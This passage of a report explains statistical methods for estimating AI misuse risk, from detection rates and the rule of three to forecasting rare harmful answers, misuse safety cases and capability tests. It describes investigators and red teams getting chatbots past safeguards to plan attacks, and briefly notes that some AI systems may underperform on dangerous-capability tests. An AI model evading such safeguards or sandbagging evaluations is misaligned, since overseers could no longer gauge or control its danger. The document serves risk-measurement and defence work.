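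Companies could make their counts much more useful by publishing how much they searched alongside how much they found. The IWF does this for Image Intercept, a tool that checks uploads against its list of known material. In a 2025 pilot, the tool scanned 12,607,541 items and matched 16,339, or 0.13%. If scans and matches both double next year, readers will see that the rate has not changed.

Amazon's figure of "billions" of items scanned is too vague to calculate a precise rate. Its 4,376 confirmed files are about 2.2 per million if it scanned two billion items, and 0.5 per million if it scanned nine billion. Besides the number of items scanned, companies would need to publish how many matches a person had confirmed and any change in the matching threshold or the kind of data they search. Even then, a rate based on matching would cover only known files. Measuring newly made material would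 require people to examine a sample of files that matched nothing.

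## Severe misuse that has never been observed

Analysts can estimate the total amount of fraud or abuse imagery by dividing the number of confirmed cases by the detection rate. This doesn't work for the worst kind of misuse, in which an AI model helps someone kill large numbers of people with a biological or chemical weapon. There are no confirmed cases, so the estimate would always be zero. Analysts can instead calculate how much misuse could have gone undetected, or estimate the parts of the risk separately and combine them.

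### What companies and governments had reported by late 2026

The closest known cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes five uses of Claude that could have supported biological weapons development. In one, researchers sought help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. In another, a researcher was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

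In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. His description goes further than the published evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying that the cases show what its models can do but cannot show that anyone would use these capabilities to develop real weapons.

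Some requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT have been more open. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked it how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Most of the questions concerned poisons. Experts later judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, a step it says it takes when a threat is credible.

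Some people have used chatbots before carrying out attacks. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, by researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes two such cases, a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas and the stabbing of three pupils at a Finnish school. Neither attacker used a biological or chemical weapon.

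Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that US federal investigators posing as members of the public persuaded four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help them plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the power grid. The test shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often real attackers have got past them.

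None of these reports describes a completed mass-casualty weapon built with a model's help. An attack that killed thousands would be hard to miss, so the absence of a known case is good evidence that such attacks have not been common. It is weaker evidence that AI has played no part in any outbreak, since Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be difficult to distinguish from a natural one. It is even weaker evidence that nobody has used AI to prepare an attack. Anthropic regards openly stated malicious intent as a sign of an unsophisticated user, so the most dangerous users may also be harder to catch.

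Google (2026) used similar reasoning about cyberattacks in testimony to Congress. It had confirmed only one case in which attackers used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and those attackers were criminals. It inferred that states had been doing the same without being detected. This inference is plausible because states have more resources and better ways of hiding, but it doesn't show how many cases there are.

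### The rule of three

Suppose the operator of a hosted AI service checks *n* randomly chosen sessions and finds no severe misuse. If the true share of such sessions is *p*, the chance of finding none follows the same formula as for random chip inspections:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The operator wants the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

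p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* random checks find no severe misuse, its true share is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the share were higher, the checks would find at least one case more than 95% of the time.

With 1,000 checks, the limit is 0.3%. If the service handles 10 million sessions, up to 30,000 of them could involve severe misuse, though the true number may well be zero. Lowering the limit to 30 sessions would take a million checks, or about eight years of full-time work at one minute each. If only one of the 10 million sessions were bad, the operator would have to check 9.5 million to have a 95% chance of including it.

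These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every case they see. If they or their software catch only a fraction of cases, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ (sensitivity × n)

For 1,000 checks that find nothing, this gives:

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the share | Sessions out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 300,000 |
| Unknown | None | No limit |

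The last row applies because the checks' sensitivity is unknown and could be zero, in which case they would find nothing however much misuse there was. This is a problem for severe misuse because operators have no confirmed cases on which to test a detector. In two of Anthropic's five cases, the company's biological classifier largely failed to impede researchers working on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were working on new compounds that could also become medicines.

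The rule also requires random checks. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the company chose which activity to search, the result can't be used to estimate an upper limit on misuse by its other users.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The rule of three treats all harmless answers to dangerous requests alike, whether the model had a one-in-a-billion chance of complying or a one-in-three chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

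A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A developer can measure it by submitting the query many times, or calculate the probability of one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Even very small probabilities matter on a large service. If users send a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

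The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p). In many distributions, the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit such a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. This is equivalent to assuming that the worst probability among *n* queries follows:

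−ln p(worst) = C × n⁻ᵏ

The fitted line determines *C* and *k*. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The exponent of ten has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Worst query's chance of a harmful answer |
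|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

In this example, a developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure. A user who took the worst of 100,000 queries and repeated it 60 times would probably succeed.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

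The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% above, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of at least 3,000. Most of these large errors must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

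Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The method assumes that real users' queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model, and the test queries would not represent an attacker who invents a new approach. Practical use also requires extrapolating further than the experiments did. They covered increases in the number of queries of up to about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Even a perfect forecast would cover only the model's answers, not what a person could do with them.

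### A safety case for misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to estimate the harm itself. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They split the risk as follows:

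expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

A person's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. Experts estimate how long people are willing to persist and how the chance of success grows with time, both without AI and with an unrestricted model. Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attackers down. To measure the delay, the developer pays a "red team" to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long it takes. If an unrestricted model would give a novice a certain chance of success after one month, and evading the safeguards takes another two, the novice needs three months to reach the same chance, and many will have given up by then.

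The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. They assume that safeguards triple the time needed:

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unrestricted AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.075% | 1.07% | 0.15% |

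If there are ten attempts a year and each success kills 10,000 people, the unrestricted model adds about 1,000 expected deaths a year to the number expected without AI, and the safeguarded model adds 75.

Only one of the model's seven inputs, the time needed to evade safeguards, comes from a direct test of the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm per success, how long people persist and their chances of success without AI. They also use capability tests to help estimate the chances of success with an unrestricted model and how quickly a novice would use it. If the example had one attempt a year instead of ten, the safeguarded model would add 7.5 expected deaths, and with 100 attempts it would add 750. More red-teaming would not show which figure was right, because it does not measure the number of attempts.

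Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest choosing values that overstate the risk, while warning that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

The model also treats attempts as independent, although one published method of evading the safeguards could help every attacker at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure with example values and found that the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit. A developer who could fix the problem within a month would therefore stay below that limit. The argument is much harder to make for harms that require only a few requests or a few days.

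The safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. The scientists in Anthropic's cases had professional training, and some had state support. A developer could therefore satisfy every step of the argument and still know little about the risk from people like them.

### Capability tests as lower estimates

A developer can avoid most of these guesses if it can show that its model is too weak to help an attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this argument an "inability safety case". The argument relies on dangerous capability tests, in which evaluators try to get the model to perform tasks that an attacker would need.

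Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, explain why such tests tend to underestimate danger. Their mathematical model places danger on a single scale and uses the highest level that any test has demonstrated as the estimate. A test can miss a capability that the system has, but the researchers assume that it never detects one that the system lacks, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true level.

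They also calculate the chance of overlooking a system that has crossed a danger threshold. If tests detect capabilities at a rate *k* per level of danger, the chance that they miss everything over a distance *d* above the threshold is:

e^(−k × d)

In one illustration, the threshold is at level 5 and the system has reached level 10. If the rate is 0.5 throughout, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If evaluators have few tests for the most dangerous capabilities, so that the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to e^(−0.9), or 41%. The rates are hypothetical, but they show how a shortage of difficult tests can make a dangerous system look safe.

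Evaluators may also miss capabilities that appear only when tools are used together. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns of this for general AI systems and specialised biological software. Bova and colleagues write that some systems may have an incentive to underperform.

Tests can also overstate danger. A model that answers virology questions well may be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, so a high score is a lower bound on real-world danger only if the test resembles the real task. Bova and colleagues leave such false positives out of their model but suggest adding them.

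Evaluators can refute a claim that misuse is impossible with one convincing success, but repeated failures don't prove the claim, because the evaluators may not have tried hard enough. To support it, a developer needs an upper estimate of the model's capability, which means that skilled evaluators with an unrestricted version, good tools and plenty of time would have to fail by a wide margin. Even then, the result would apply only to that model and those tools. Volz reports that Anthropic's tests in 2025 found that its older models could not meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, but the company considers its current models more able to complete complex research.

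### Four years without a disaster

Some observers find the record so far reassuring. Pearl argues that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, and that most of the alleged help to attackers has been general advice and encouragement. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, biosecurity experts interviewed by the New York Times still considered a major biological attack unlikely, although they thought AI could lower the barrier to one.

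The absence of a disaster is evidence, but the four years since ChatGPT's release are a short record. If the annual chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe had been constant, four years without one would put it below 53% with 95% confidence, since 0.47⁴ is about 5%. (The shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for so few years.) This bound adds little, because anyone would have believed the chance was below 53% without the data.

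The record is also weak evidence about whether safeguards work. In the invented example above, the chance of four years without a success would be 94% with the safeguarded model and 65% with the unrestricted one. That outcome would be unsurprising with either model, even though the unrestricted one adds 13 times as much risk.

The annual chance has probably not been constant either. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attackers more than a lack of motivation. If so, the years when models were too weak to help are poor evidence about later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected number of disasters doubles every year. Four years without one would then be compatible with a 96% chance of at least one in the fifth.

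Users and attackers also change. The developers of the platform for life scientists in Anthropic's report learned to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Pearl suggests that models as capable as today's most advanced systems could be available without safeguards in perhaps two years. But defences also improve, and an attacker still needs materials and practical skill that a chatbot cannot supply. The years without observed severe misuse make it unlikely that the models of that period made mass-casualty attacks easy for many people who wanted to commit them, but they are weak evidence about a few capable attackers using newer models.

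Failed attempts and serious safety incidents should be more common than disasters, so records of them could reveal a change in the risk sooner. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. These reports would still leave out anything the developers failed to notice.
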